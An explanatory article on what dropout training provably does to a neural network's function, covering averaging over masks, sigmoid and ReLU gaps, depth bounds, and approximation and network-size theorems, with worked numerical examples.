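# What dropout training provably does to the function a neural network computes

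## Dropout, and the three things a theorem about it can describe

Dropout is a method of training neural networks in which a random part of the network is missing at every training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit its training examples closely and then do worse on new ones. Most theorists start from the fuller account in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014). The procedure is simple to state, but its effect on the function the trained network computes is much harder to determine, and the answers so far cover simplified networks under stated assumptions.

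### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. Common choices are the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a curved or kinked activation function, a network of any depth would compute only a linear function of its input. Hidden units are those between the input and the output, and the width m of a hidden layer is the number of units in it.

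The training loss is the average gap between the network's predictions and the targets over its training examples. The squared loss measures each gap as (prediction − target)². Classifiers usually use a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

At each step, gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales the size of these moves. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, computes each step's derivatives on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

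### Removing units at random

Dropout adds a mask to this procedure: a random list of zeros and ones, with one entry rⱼ for each unit j of the chosen layer. An entry is 1 with probability q, the keep probability, and 0 otherwise, independently of the other entries. The output aⱼ of unit j then becomes

(rⱼ / q) · aⱼ

so a removed unit passes on nothing and a kept unit passes on its output enlarged by 1/q. Both the prediction and the derivatives come from this masked network, and the next step draws a new mask. After training, the full network makes the predictions, with every unit present and no enlargement.

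The factor 1/q is there to keep each unit's output right on average, since q · (1/q) = 1. The multiplier rⱼ/q still varies from step to step. Its square averages q · (1/q²) = 1/q, so its variance is 1/q − 1 = (1 − q)/q. This quantity, the dropout strength λ, multiplies most of the penalties that theorists have derived. It is 1 when half the units go and 1/9 when a tenth of them do. (The dropout rate is 1 − q. Readers of the original papers should watch the letter p, which is the chance of keeping a unit in Srivastava and colleagues and the chance of removing it in much later work.)

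Hinton and colleagues kept units with probability one half, left them unscaled in training, and halved their outgoing weights for prediction. Srivastava and colleagues did the same for a general keep probability q, multiplying the weights by q. They pointed out that scaling the kept units by 1/q during training is equivalent once one adjusts the learning rate and the starting weights. The standard libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use the 1/q version (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Drop Dropout*).

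Later theorems concern several variants, which differ in what the mask removes:

- Input masking removes entries of the input itself, such as single pixels.
- Hidden-unit masking, the standard form, removes units between input and output.
- Connection masking, or DropConnect, draws a separate zero or one for every single weight.
- Layer masking, also known as layer dropout or stochastic depth, skips whole layers, which is possible in residual networks because each layer there adds its result to what it received, and a skipped layer just hands its input on.

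Theorems also differ in how often the mask changes. Srivastava and colleagues drew a new mask for every training example, while some proofs assume one mask per step for the entire training set. Both approaches have the same average over masks, but the random variation around that average differs.

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. Hinton and colleagues removed half the hidden units, but BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 0.1, and the reports on the LLaMA models don't mention dropout, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025). Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters, in a single pass over the data, and the versions without dropout had lower loss and better scores on grammar and question answering. This is perhaps not surprising, since a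 model that sees each text once has little chance to overfit. Elhoushi and colleagues cite evidence that dropout still helps when data are scarce or training makes several passes. They also want to bring layer dropout back to large-scale training, largely because skipping layers saves computation. Their best settings cut the arithmetic of training by up to 25% at similar or lower loss.

### The original explanations

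Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons why removing units should help. One is that it reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a hidden unit may become useful only together with several particular units whose errors it corrects, and such combinations tend to fail on new data. When any of those other units may be removed, each unit has to be useful more or less by itself.

Their other reason is model averaging. A network with n removable units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks, one for each mask, which all share weights. Each step trains one of them on an example. The full network is then used in place of an average of all their predictions. An average of many models nearly always predicts better than the individual models do.

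Both were conjectures, and Srivastava and colleagues introduced the co-adaptation account with "we hypothesize". Their evidence in 2014 was mainly visual. They trained two small networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reproduce images of handwritten digits. Individual units appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but no unit in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful on its own. This is suggestive, but it relies on judging pictures, and a proof would first need a definition of co-adaptation. Theorists have since disagreed about whether dropout prevents co-adaptation. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dropout* that it does, against earlier work by Helmbold and Long. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) wrote in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* that both intuitions "remain hypothetical".

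### The loss averaged over masks

The averaging idea does contain something that one can prove in a few lines, at least for the squared loss. Fix the weights, one input and its target y. Let F be the output of the masked network, which is random because the mask is, and let F̄ be its average over all masks. Then

F − y = (F − F̄) + (F̄ − y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (F − F̄)², (F̄ − y)² and the cross term 2(F − F̄)(F̄ − y). Now average over masks. In the cross term F̄ − y is a constant and F − F̄ averages to zero, so the whole term disappears. What is left is

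average of (F − y)² = (F̄ − y)² + variance of F.

The loss averaged over masks equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. The derivation works for any depth, activation function or mask pattern, but it relies on the squared loss.

Suppose an output is the sum of two hidden units' contributions, 2 and 1, and q = 1/2, so dropout doubles the contribution of each unit it keeps. The four masks are equally likely and give the outputs 0 (both removed), 4 (only the first kept), 2 (only the second kept) and 6 (both kept). The mean is 3, which is also the full network's output. The deviations from the mean are −3, 1, −1 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If the target is 4, the squared errors are 16, 0, 4 and 4. Their average is 6, which equals (3 − 4)² + 5, in agreement with the identity.

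If the two units instead contribute 1.5 each, the full network still outputs 3, but the masked outputs are 0, 3, 3 and 6, and the variance falls to 4.5. Both networks have the same ordinary training loss on this input, but the loss averaged over masks is lower for the even split.

When the masked layer feeds straight into a linear output and unit j contributes cⱼ, the masked output is the sum of (rⱼ/q)cⱼ. Its average is the full network's output, and because the mask entries are independent, its variance is λ times the sum of the cⱼ². Here λ = 1, so the variances are 2² + 1² = 5 and 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

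Averaging over the training examples as well gives the dropout objective, which is the training loss of the masked network averaged over all masks. The amount by which it exceeds the training loss of the full network is the dropout penalty. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss, Arora and colleagues write the penalty as

λ · Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² · (average of aⱼ² over the training inputs)

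where uⱼ is the list of weights leading out of unit j. This is the two-unit sum again, with several outputs and many examples. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) contains the matching result for deep networks without activation functions, also by expanding the square. When further nonlinear layers follow the masked one, the average output generally differs from the full network's output, and the penalty is no longer just a variance. For the logistic loss the usual substitute is a second-order approximation, which *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) develops and which becomes exact in linear regression.

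Because a variance is never negative, the squared error of a full network with a linear output is at most the average squared error of the masked networks. Hinton and colleagues stated this in 2012, and it is the part of the original model-averaging explanation that holds exactly. The co-adaptation explanation is less clearly supported. Suppose one unit contributes 3 to the output and a second contributes nothing, so the variance is 9. Making the second unit a copy of the first and halving both outgoing weights lowers the variance to 4.5 and leaves the output unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues had called such copying a poor way for a network to become robust, but the averaged loss favours it when the network has idle units.

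### Output, minimiser and path

Statements about trained networks do not always follow from these formulas. Theorems about dropout concern three different objects.

The simplest of the three is the output of a network with fixed weights, where only the mask is random. A theorem can describe the output's average, its spread, or which functions it can approximate. For example, *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks* (Manita, 2020) proves that for a given target function and tolerance, there is a network with random connection masks whose output is within that tolerance of the target with high probability. The proof constructs the networks by hand and does not address whether gradient descent would find one.

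The minimiser of the dropout objective is a setting of the weights that is not random once the training data are given. In the two-unit example, let the contributions a and b be the adjustable weights and let the target be 3. The dropout objective is (a + b − 3)² + a² + b². Its minimum is at a = b = 1, where the full network outputs 2. The average output of the masked networks equals the full network's output at every setting of the weights, including those that hit the target exactly, but the minimiser misses the target by a third. The equality of these outputs therefore does not tell us where the objective has its minimum.

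The path is the sequence of weights that the random training steps produce. The derivatives of the masked loss at the minimiser a = b = 1, with q = 1/2 and target 3, are as follows.

| Units kept | Masked output | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| second only | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each column of derivatives averages to zero because the weights are at a minimum, but three of the four masks give a nonzero step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights jump from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1), (1, 1.4) or (0.6, 0.6), and they keep moving unless the learning rate shrinks. Chizat and colleagues write the derivative in a general dropout step as the sum of the derivative of the full network's loss, the derivative of the dropout penalty, and noise that averages to zero. A theorem about the minimiser covers the first two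 terms but not the noise.

For linear regression with a fixed learning rate, mathematicians can describe the path of the weights quite precisely. Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, showed that if the learning rate is small enough, the influence of the starting weights shrinks exponentially fast and the weights settle into a fixed probability distribution, within which they keep fluctuating. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber had proved earlier that for a large class of data sets the noise from the masks does not die out.

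The noise can also affect how well the trained network predicts. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, trained recurrent language models while averaging the loss over several masks at each step, which reduces the noise but leaves the dropout objective unchanged. Performance on held-out text got worse as the number of masks grew, and it recovered when they added artificial noise of the same size as the noise they had removed. Conversely, in very wide networks at ordinary learning rates, the penalty disappears from the training path although it remains in the objective.

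## How removing units changes the average output

The full network makes the predictions. Its output exactly equals the average output of the masked networks if the whole network is linear, or if its only masked layer feeds a linear output. A nonlinear function above a masked layer generally makes the two differ, and it is harder to say by how much.

### Networks that average exactly

In a network without activation functions whose hidden layers are all masked, the output is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes its input, times the weights along it, times a multiplier r/q for each masked unit it passes through. Each multiplier averages 1. If the masks of different layers are independent, the average of the product of these multipliers is the product of their averages, which is also 1. Each path's average contribution therefore equals its contribution in the full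 network, and so the average output equals the full network's output. Baldi and Sadowski proved this layer by layer for arbitrary keep probabilities in *Understanding Dropout*, and the result also holds for connection masking.

The average output can depend on whether dropout masks are independent between layers, but not on whether they are independent within a layer. Removing a layer's units in fixed pairs would not change the average output, since the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent. But if the same mask entry governs two successive units on a path, the path's multiplier is (r/q)², which averages 1/q. At q = 1/2, the path then contributes twice what it should on average.

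*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) tested the linear case numerically on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the ReLU activations removed. The average output over 1,000 random masks differed from the full network's output by 0.005 in a fully connected network and by 0.045 in a convolutional one. Since the equality is exact, these differences presumably come from sampling only 1,000 masks.

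In the second exact case, a single masked layer feeds a linear output. The layers below it can have any depth and any nonlinearity, because for a given input they produce fixed numbers aⱼ, and the output is still linear in the mask.

Many theorems about dropout mask only the last hidden layer because the average masked output then equals the full network's output. With the squared loss, the dropout penalty is then just the variance of the masked output. If a lower layer is masked, these two outputs can differ, and the analysis also has to account for that difference.

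### Sigmoid and softmax outputs

Classifiers usually end in a logistic (sigmoid) unit or, for several labels, a softmax. A logistic unit that receives the sum z outputs σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probability it assigns to label 1. By the argument above, the average of z over masks is still the full network's z, but the average of σ(z) is generally not σ of that average.

Suppose a single masked unit contributes 2 to z and q = 1/2. Then z is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the masked outputs are σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(4) = 0.982. Their arithmetic mean is 0.741. Without masking, z = 2 and the output is σ(2) = 0.881.

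The number 0.881 is an average too, though of a different kind. Let G be the geometric mean of the masked outputs O, with each output weighted by the probability of its mask, and let G′ be the geometric mean of the complements 1 − O. The normalised geometric mean is G/(G + G′). For the logistic function, (1 − σ(z))/σ(z) = e⁻ᶻ. Dividing G′ by G therefore gives a geometric mean of the numbers e⁻ᶻ, which is e raised to minus the average of z. Hence

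G/(G + G′) = 1/(1 + G′/G) = σ(average of z),

and this is what the full unit computes. In the example G is √(0.5 × 0.982) = 0.701 and G′ is √(0.5 × 0.018) = 0.095, and 0.701/0.796 is 0.881, as it should be.

The softmax works the same way. The log probability of label k is zₖ minus a term shared by all labels. Averaging this log probability over masks replaces zₖ with the full network's zₖ, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the shared term. Hinton and colleagues stated this in 2012 for one hidden layer at q = 1/2. Baldi and Sadowski proved the logistic version for any values of z with any probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the masks are generated.

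*The dropout learning algorithm* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2014) shows that among functions with values between 0 and 1, only logistic curves and constants map the average input to the normalised geometric mean of the outputs for every choice of inputs and probabilities. When shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hyperbolic tangent is a logistic curve and so qualifies, but the arctangent does not.

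Hinton and colleagues noted that the kind of average the full network computes gives the correct label a higher log probability than the masked networks do on average, unless the masked networks all agree. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2016) used the concavity of the logarithm to prove that the arithmetic mean has the same advantage for any architecture. Neither mean is always better. In the example above, the losses (negative log probabilities of the correct label) are as follows.

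| Prediction | Loss if the label is 1 | Loss if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked networks, losses averaged | 0.356 | 2.356 |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.741 | 0.300 | 1.351 |
| Full unit, 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |

The full unit is more confident, so it does better when the label is 1 and much worse when the label is 0. In general, if every masked output is at least one half, the normalised geometric mean is at least the arithmetic mean, and if every masked output is at most one half, it is at most the arithmetic mean. Baldi and Sadowski derived both results from Jensen's inequality without approximation.

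### A ReLU unit above masked units

By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function (one whose graph bends upwards) is at least its value at the average input. The ReLU is convex, so a ReLU unit above masked units outputs at least as much on average as it does in the full network.

Take a unit with inputs (1, 1) and weights (2, −1), and let q = 1/2. The four masks are equally likely:

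| Inputs kept | Sum z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 4 | 4 |
| second only | −2 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The sums average 1, which is also the full unit's sum, so the full unit outputs 1. The masked outputs average 1.5. The difference comes entirely from the third mask, where the ReLU replaced −2 with 0. If the second weight were +1, all four sums would be zero or positive, so the ReLU would leave them unchanged and the difference would be zero.

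The size of the gap depends on how much z varies from mask to mask. Since the ReLU of z is (z + |z|)/2, the gap is half the difference between the average of |z| and the absolute value of the average of z. This is never more than s/2, where s is the standard deviation of z. With many inputs, z is often close to normally distributed, a case Baldi and Sadowski worked out. The gap then matters mainly for units whose average z is near zero, where the ReLU has its kink. It is about 0.40 s if the average is exactly zero, 0.08 s if it is one standard deviation away, and under 0.01 s at two.

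The gap also changes the loss. Suppose the unit above is the whole network and the target is y. The masked networks have an average squared error of (1.5 − y)² + 2.75, where 2.75 is the variance of their outputs, and the full network has a squared error of (1 − y)². The difference, 4 − y, is the dropout penalty. It depends on the target, and at y = 5 it is negative, since the full network's squared error is 16 and the masked networks average 15. The full network's squared error is guaranteed to be no higher than the masked networks' average when a linear output sits directly above the only masked layer, but this guarantee can fail when a ReLU comes between them.

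In a deeper network, even the direction of the gap is unclear. If the next layer gives this unit a negative weight, the full network's sum in that layer is too high instead of too low. With many units, some weighted positively and others negatively, the errors can partly cancel.

### Deep networks of sigmoid units

Baldi and Sadowski described averaging in a deep network of logistic units by three equations, which one applies to each layer in turn. For a unit with output O, sum z and weights wⱼ on the units Oⱼ below it, they are

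1. average of O ≈ normalised geometric mean of O
2. normalised geometric mean of O = σ(average of z)
3. average of z = Σⱼ wⱼ · (average of Oⱼ)

Their kept units are not scaled up, so their third equation has the keep probability as an extra factor. With the multiplier rⱼ/q, this factor cancels. Applying the equations from the input to the output is then the same as running the full network. The second equation is the identity for logistic units. The third is exact because the chance of removing unit j does not depend on its output. Only the first is an approximation, and it is exact if every mask gives the unit the same output. The approximation isn't needed for a linear output unit, or for a logistic one if the normalised geometric mean is used as the prediction.

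How large is the error in the first equation? Let μ be the average of the unit's masked outputs and V their variance. Baldi and Sadowski estimated the arithmetic mean minus the normalised geometric mean as

V(1 − 2μ)/(1 − 2V)

and, since V can't exceed μ(1 − μ), bounded the size of this estimate by 2μ(1 − μ)|1 − 2μ|. The bound is never above about 0.19, and it is zero when μ is 0, 1/2 or 1. They concluded that the error is always small.

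However, this bound applies only to an estimate of the error. The derivation writes each output as 1/2 plus a deviation, expands in powers of the deviations, and drops the terms of third order and above. Those terms are small when the masked outputs are all near 1/2, but not when outputs are near 0 or 1. In the earlier example, with outputs 0.5 and 0.982, the formula gives an error of magnitude 0.03, while the actual error is 0.14.

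The estimate can also be nearly zero when the error is large. Suppose a logistic unit has a constant of −10 and one masked input that contributes 20, with q = 1/2. The input is doubled when it is kept, so the sum is −10 or 30, and the masked outputs are nearly 0 and nearly 1, with an average of 0.5. The full unit has z = 10 and outputs 0.99995. The true error is about 0.5, but the estimate is nearly zero because μ is almost exactly one half. Baldi and Sadowski give an artificial case in an appendix where the error approaches 1. They argue that this doesn't occur in practice because dropout keeps the weights, and therefore the variance of z, from growing too large. That is plausible, but it is a claim about training and doesn't cover every setting of the weights.

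Taylor's theorem gives a cruder bound without neglecting any terms. The second derivative of the logistic function σ never exceeds 0.097 in absolute value, so for any distribution of masks, the average of σ(z) differs from σ(average of z) by at most 0.05 times the variance of z. In the example where z is 0 or 4, the variance is 4, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual error is 0.14. If only the layer directly below is masked, the variance of z is λ Σⱼ(wⱼaⱼ)², so the bound is small when the dropout strength is low or when many units each contribute a little.

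### How the gap grows with depth

The results above concern a single unit, but in a deep network each layer receives averages that are already slightly wrong. Baldi and Sadowski argued that these errors behave like small random noise with mean zero and partly cancel in the next layer's sums. Their argument linearises each unit and treats the errors of different units as unrelated. It leaves open what happens in very large layers, where the sum of many small errors might become large. They also simulated a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 logistic units, drawing 10,000 dropout masks for each of ten inputs. The difference between a unit's average activity under dropout and its activity in the full network grew very slowly with depth and was visible only in active units.

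Ma and colleagues proved an actual bound. They call a layer approximately expectation-linear if the distance between its average masked output and its unmasked output, averaged over the inputs that the layer receives, is below some number δ. Let K be the most by which any layer of the full network can stretch a difference between two inputs (for a fully connected layer, at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix times the steepest slope of the activation function). Let s² bound the average variance, over masks, of each layer's output. Then the gap after L layers is at most Δ_L, where Δ₁ = δ and

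Δ_{L+1} = δ + K·s + K·Δ_L.

The first term is the new layer's own gap. The second comes from the random variation in what the layer receives, and the third from the gap that the layers below have already built up, stretched by at most K. (The theorem in the paper has two constants in place of K, because its masks are unscaled. Their product is K.)

As the network gets deeper, the bound levels off if K is below 1, grows linearly if K is 1, and grows exponentially if K is above 1. With δ = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the bound for ten layers is 0.12 for K = 0.5, 1.0 for K = 1 and 12.4 for K = 1.5. Ma and colleagues see this as an explanation of why dropout works well with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, a common combination at the time.

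The bound is quite loose, though. In a linear network with independent masks, δ is zero in every layer and the true gap is zero, but the bound is still positive because of the term K·s. Using the bound also requires a value for δ. Ma and colleagues prove that δ is at most 2KC/q if the inputs typically lie within a distance C, under the worst mask, of a set on which the layer averages exactly. For a logistic layer, such a set would lie near the origin, where the curve is almost straight. They also show that the gap measured on n training examples estimates the gap on new inputs to within a margin that shrinks like 1/√n, but the constant in that margin can grow exponentially with depth.

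Other results bound how far the output of a single masked network can be from that of the full network. This also bounds the error of the average output, which is at most the average error of the masked networks. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proves such a bound for fully connected networks with bounded weights, by induction on the layers, and uses it to find many different models that perform about equally well. As before, this indirect bound on the average can be loose. In a linear network, for example, the masked outputs vary widely, but their average exactly equals the full network's output.

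Depth can also keep a network with dropout close to the full network. Álvarez-López and Hernández (2025), in *Convergence, design and training of continuous-time dropout as a random batch method*, studied networks of continuous depth, where a state x changes over a time interval at a rate equal to the sum of the units' contributions. Such a network resembles a residual network with very many layers that each change x very little. A random subset of units is active for a short time h, with their contributions scaled up to compensate for the inactive units, and then a new subset is drawn. At every moment, the mean squared distance between the state with dropout and the state with all units active is at most a constant times h, so redrawing the subset four times as often halves the bound on the root-mean-square distance. The proof assumes that each unit's contribution changes at most in proportion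 to the change in x, which ReLU units satisfy. The constant depends on the smallest keep probability and on how strongly the units' summed contribution varies between draws.

This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' bound, in which every added layer brings in random variation of a fixed size. Here a shorter interval also reduces the effect of each draw, and many small independent disturbances average out.

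### Early tests

In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) used networks small enough to run every mask instead of sampling. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and a logistic output, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) masks. They trained 50 such networks on each of seven two-way classification tasks (four pairs of MNIST digits, two pairs of forest types and one artificial problem). On every task, the full network's test error did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean of the masked networks' predictions. The test errors of the geometric and arithmetic means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

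This is decent evidence that the full network approximates the average well in classification, but weaker evidence that their outputs are close. A two-way classifier's decision changes only when its output crosses one half, so outputs of 0.741 and 0.881 count as perfect agreement. The networks were also tiny, and training had stopped when the full network did best on validation data, which may have slightly favoured it in the comparison.

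In larger networks, Ma and colleagues did find that the full network was less accurate than an average over masked networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the full network misclassified 12.82% of test images, and the average over 100 masked networks misclassified 12.16%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 37.22% and 36.01%. When they added a term to the training loss that penalises the squared distance between masked and full outputs, the full network's error fell to 12.20% on CIFAR-10 and 36.25% on CIFAR-100, about as good as averaging. So using the full network instead of the average added roughly one percentage point of error at most, and training could remove most of it.

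Warde-Farley and colleagues also tested whether averaging explains why dropout works. They trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with one fixed mask and its own resampled training set, and combined their predictions with the geometric mean. The combined prediction had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. The 360 networks used the learning rates and other settings of the dropout network, so the comparison is not entirely fair to them. In another experiment, the researchers kept the random masks but changed the objective so that each step improved the whole ensemble's prediction instead of the current masked network's. These networks did no better than networks trained the ordinary way. Both results suggest that dropout helps more through its effect on the shared weights during training than through averaging predictions afterwards.

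## Which functions a network can compute while units are being removed

The masked networks can match a target function on average even if none of them comes close to it. For example, outputs of 0 and 6 average to 3. A stricter test is to fix the weights, draw one mask and use the resulting network for every input. The question is then how closely that single random network can approximate a given target, and how large it has to be. The theorems on this question are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them.

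The random output is accurate if its average is near the target and its variance is small, by the identity for the squared error. Copying units reduces the variance, since splitting a unit's contribution to a linear output equally among N copies divides the variance of that contribution by N. But copying does not correct a wrong average, and a ReLU above a masked layer generally shifts the average.

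### Approximation with the masks on

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, when masks remove hidden units, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with its average output. At the same time, the variance of its output can approximate any continuous non-negative function, including one that is zero everywhere.

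With one hidden layer, the variance is less flexible. It equals λ times the sum of the squared contributions of the units, and the square of a ReLU of a linear function is convex in the input. The variance at a point between two inputs therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the variance is read as the network's uncertainty, the uncertainty cannot be low at two clusters of data and high between them. This constraint does not prevent approximation, because a variance near zero satisfies it.

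Removing inputs limits how accurately a network can compute some functions. Suppose the network has a single input x, which the mask removes with probability 1 − q. When x is removed, the network gives the same output for x = 0 and x = 1. If the target differs by 1 between these points, the output is off by at least 1/2 at one of them. Extra copies of units inside the network don't help, since they all depend on the same missing input. Foong and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for networks of any depth.

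Manita and four co-authors replaced the ReLU-specific construction with an algebraic identity that works for removed units and removed connections alike. Take a network with one masked connection of weight w, and write Ψ(w) for its output at some input. If the mask multiplies the weight by 0 or 1 without the factor 1/q, the average output is qΨ(w) + (1 − q)Ψ(0). Solving for the original network gives

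Ψ(w) = (1/q) · (average masked output) − λΨ(0).

The mask does not affect Ψ(0), the network without the connection. So a weighted sum of the masked network and this smaller network equals the original network on average, however nonlinear Ψ is.

The same step extends to n connections by induction. The average masked output is the original network's output times the probability that no connection is dropped, plus terms for smaller networks. Each smaller network, down to the empty one, is a combination of averages of masked networks, so the original network is too. If the masks are independent, the average for each subnetwork with k of the n connections has coefficient (1/q)ᵏ(−λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With two connections and q = 1/2, the coefficients are 4 for the full network, −2 for each single-connection network and 1 for the empty network.

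The proof of the first theorem then has three steps. An ordinary network approximates the target, the identity turns it into a random network with the right average, and averaging many independent copies shrinks the variance. The identity holds for any activation function, provided the mask has a positive probability of removing nothing, but the ordinary network still needs an activation function that lets it approximate the target. With one hidden layer, any non-polynomial activation function works.

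These constructions require large networks. A network with 20 connections has about a million subnetworks, and at q = 1/2 the absolute values of their coefficients add up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Manita acknowledges that such constructions are not feasible in practice.

### The same weights without the masks

Weights that work with the masks on can fail in the full network. In Manita's example, the target is max(0, x − 1), which a single ReLU unit computes with one connection in and one out. If either connection is missing, the output is zero. At q = 1/2, the masked network outputs 4 · max(0, x − 1) with probability 1/4 and zero otherwise, so the coefficient 4 makes the average output correct. Averaging enough copies brings the output as close to the target as desired.

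For prediction, however, the full network replaces each mask entry with its average, 1/2. It then computes 4 · ½ · max(0, x/2 − 1) = max(0, x − 2), which is 1 too low at every input above 2. Adding copies doesn't reduce this error, because the full network of every copy makes the same one.

The second theorem provides weights that work both with units removed and in the full network. Its proof applies copying to the sum each unit receives, not only to the final output. In the example, one masked connection delivers 0 or 4 when x = 2. A hundred parallel connections, each carrying a hundredth of x, together deliver 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ReLU then receives nearly the same sum as in the full network, so the two outputs nearly agree.

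Each parallel connection needs its own copy of the layers below it, so the construction branches backwards from the output like a tree. There is only one copy of the input, so an extra first layer has to make more, which requires the stronger assumptions. That layer's activation function must be zero at 0 and have a slope on each side of 0, and the two slopes must not add up to zero. The other activation functions must be continuous. ReLU meets these conditions, and the version Manita and co-authors published in 2022 includes the ReLU result for removed units as well as removed connections.

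Dropout training evaluates only masked networks, so it is not obvious why the full network should predict well. The second theorem rules out one possible difficulty by showing that some weights work for both the masked networks and the full network.

### How large the network must be

Yao (2026), in *Approximation Property of Dropout Neural Networks*, worked out how the required network size grows with accuracy when connections are removed. The networks use ReLU units, and an independent mask entry determines whether each connection is kept, including those into the output. Biases are never removed. Size counts both connections and units, and the weights may be arbitrarily large.

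The targets are functions of d numbers between 0 and 1 whose values and derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ, one draw of the masks must give a function within ε of the target at every input. Yao proved that the size needed for the hardest such target grows as

ε^(−max(d/s, 2)),

up to powers of log(1/ε). This holds for a fixed keep probability q < 1 and a fixed δ below both 1/2 and 1 − q. The depth must be at least some constant that depends on d and s, and may grow no faster than log(1/ε).

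The exponent d/s comes from approximating the target function, and it also applies to networks without dropout at these depths. If the input cube is divided into cells of side h and the target is approximated by a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each, the error is of order hˢ. An error of ε therefore requires h to be about ε^(1/s), which gives about ε^(−d/s) cells. Conversely, about that many small bumps fit in the cube, each pointing up or down independently, and a network within ε of the resulting function must get every bump's direction right. A network of limited depth can produce all the patterns only if enough connections survive the mask.

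The exponent 2 comes from the random output connections, and it appears even for the target (1 + x₁)/2, where x₁ is the first input. The output has to rise by 1/2 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. If N output connections share this rise equally, its standard deviation over masks is ½√(λ/N). For q = 1/2, reducing that to 0.01 takes 2,500 connections. Depth doesn't help, because even a hidden network that computes the target perfectly has to pass its result through the masked output connections.

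A large variance alone would not prove that this cost is unavoidable. The network ½ + (r/2)x₁, with a single zero-or-one mask entry r, has a large variance but equals the target exactly whenever r = 1, which has probability q. This is why δ has to be below 1 − q. Yao's proof instead lowers the keep probability slightly, by a factor of 1 − 512ε. The rise then typically misses 1/2 by much more than the allowed error. Only a sum over many connections can react so strongly to such a small change, and the count comes out as at least

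λ log(1/δ) / (2¹⁹ε²).

The theorem establishes the growth rate, but its constant is very weak. At the largest error it covers, ε = 1/1024, with q = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, it guarantees only that a network needs at least ten connections. As an upper bound, Yao gives a network that needs about 159,000 hidden units to stay within 0.01 of this target with 99% probability at q = 1/2, whereas a single connection would be enough without masks.

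If every cell had its own polynomial and every polynomial needed ε⁻² copies, the total number of copies would be ε⁻² times the number of cells. Yao avoids this by starting from a coarse approximation and adding corrections on finer and finer grids. The grid at level j has cells of side 2⁻ʲ and about 2ʲᵈ corrections, each of size about 2⁻ʲˢ. A smaller correction can have a larger relative error, so the number of copies it needs is proportional to the square of its size. Level j therefore needs about ε⁻² · 2^(j(d − 2s)) copies, up to logarithmic factors.

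When d = 2 and s = 2, ignoring constants, resolving the target would require a network size of about ε⁻¹, and averaging out the masks requires ε⁻². For ε = 0.01, these are 100 (one for each cell of side 0.1) and 10,000. Each finer level needs a quarter of the size of the one before, so all levels together need only a third more than the coarsest. The total therefore stays near ε⁻², rather than the ε⁻³ that multiplying the two requirements would give. Halving the error makes a network with random connections four times as large, compared with twice as large for an ordinary network. When d exceeds 2s, the finest level dominates and the exponent is d/s, so removal no longer changes the rate.

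The depth limit matters only in that second case, since the ε⁻² bound holds at any depth. Yao's upper bound contains a factor q⁻⁹, which is 512 at q = 1/2 and probably not optimal. The factor comes from applying Manita's identity to small circuits of four connections, where there are only 16 subnetworks to combine. Yao developed the new arguments with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. An earlier draft, written without its help, gave an exponent of 2 + (2d + 2)/s, which is 5 in the example, and no lower bound.

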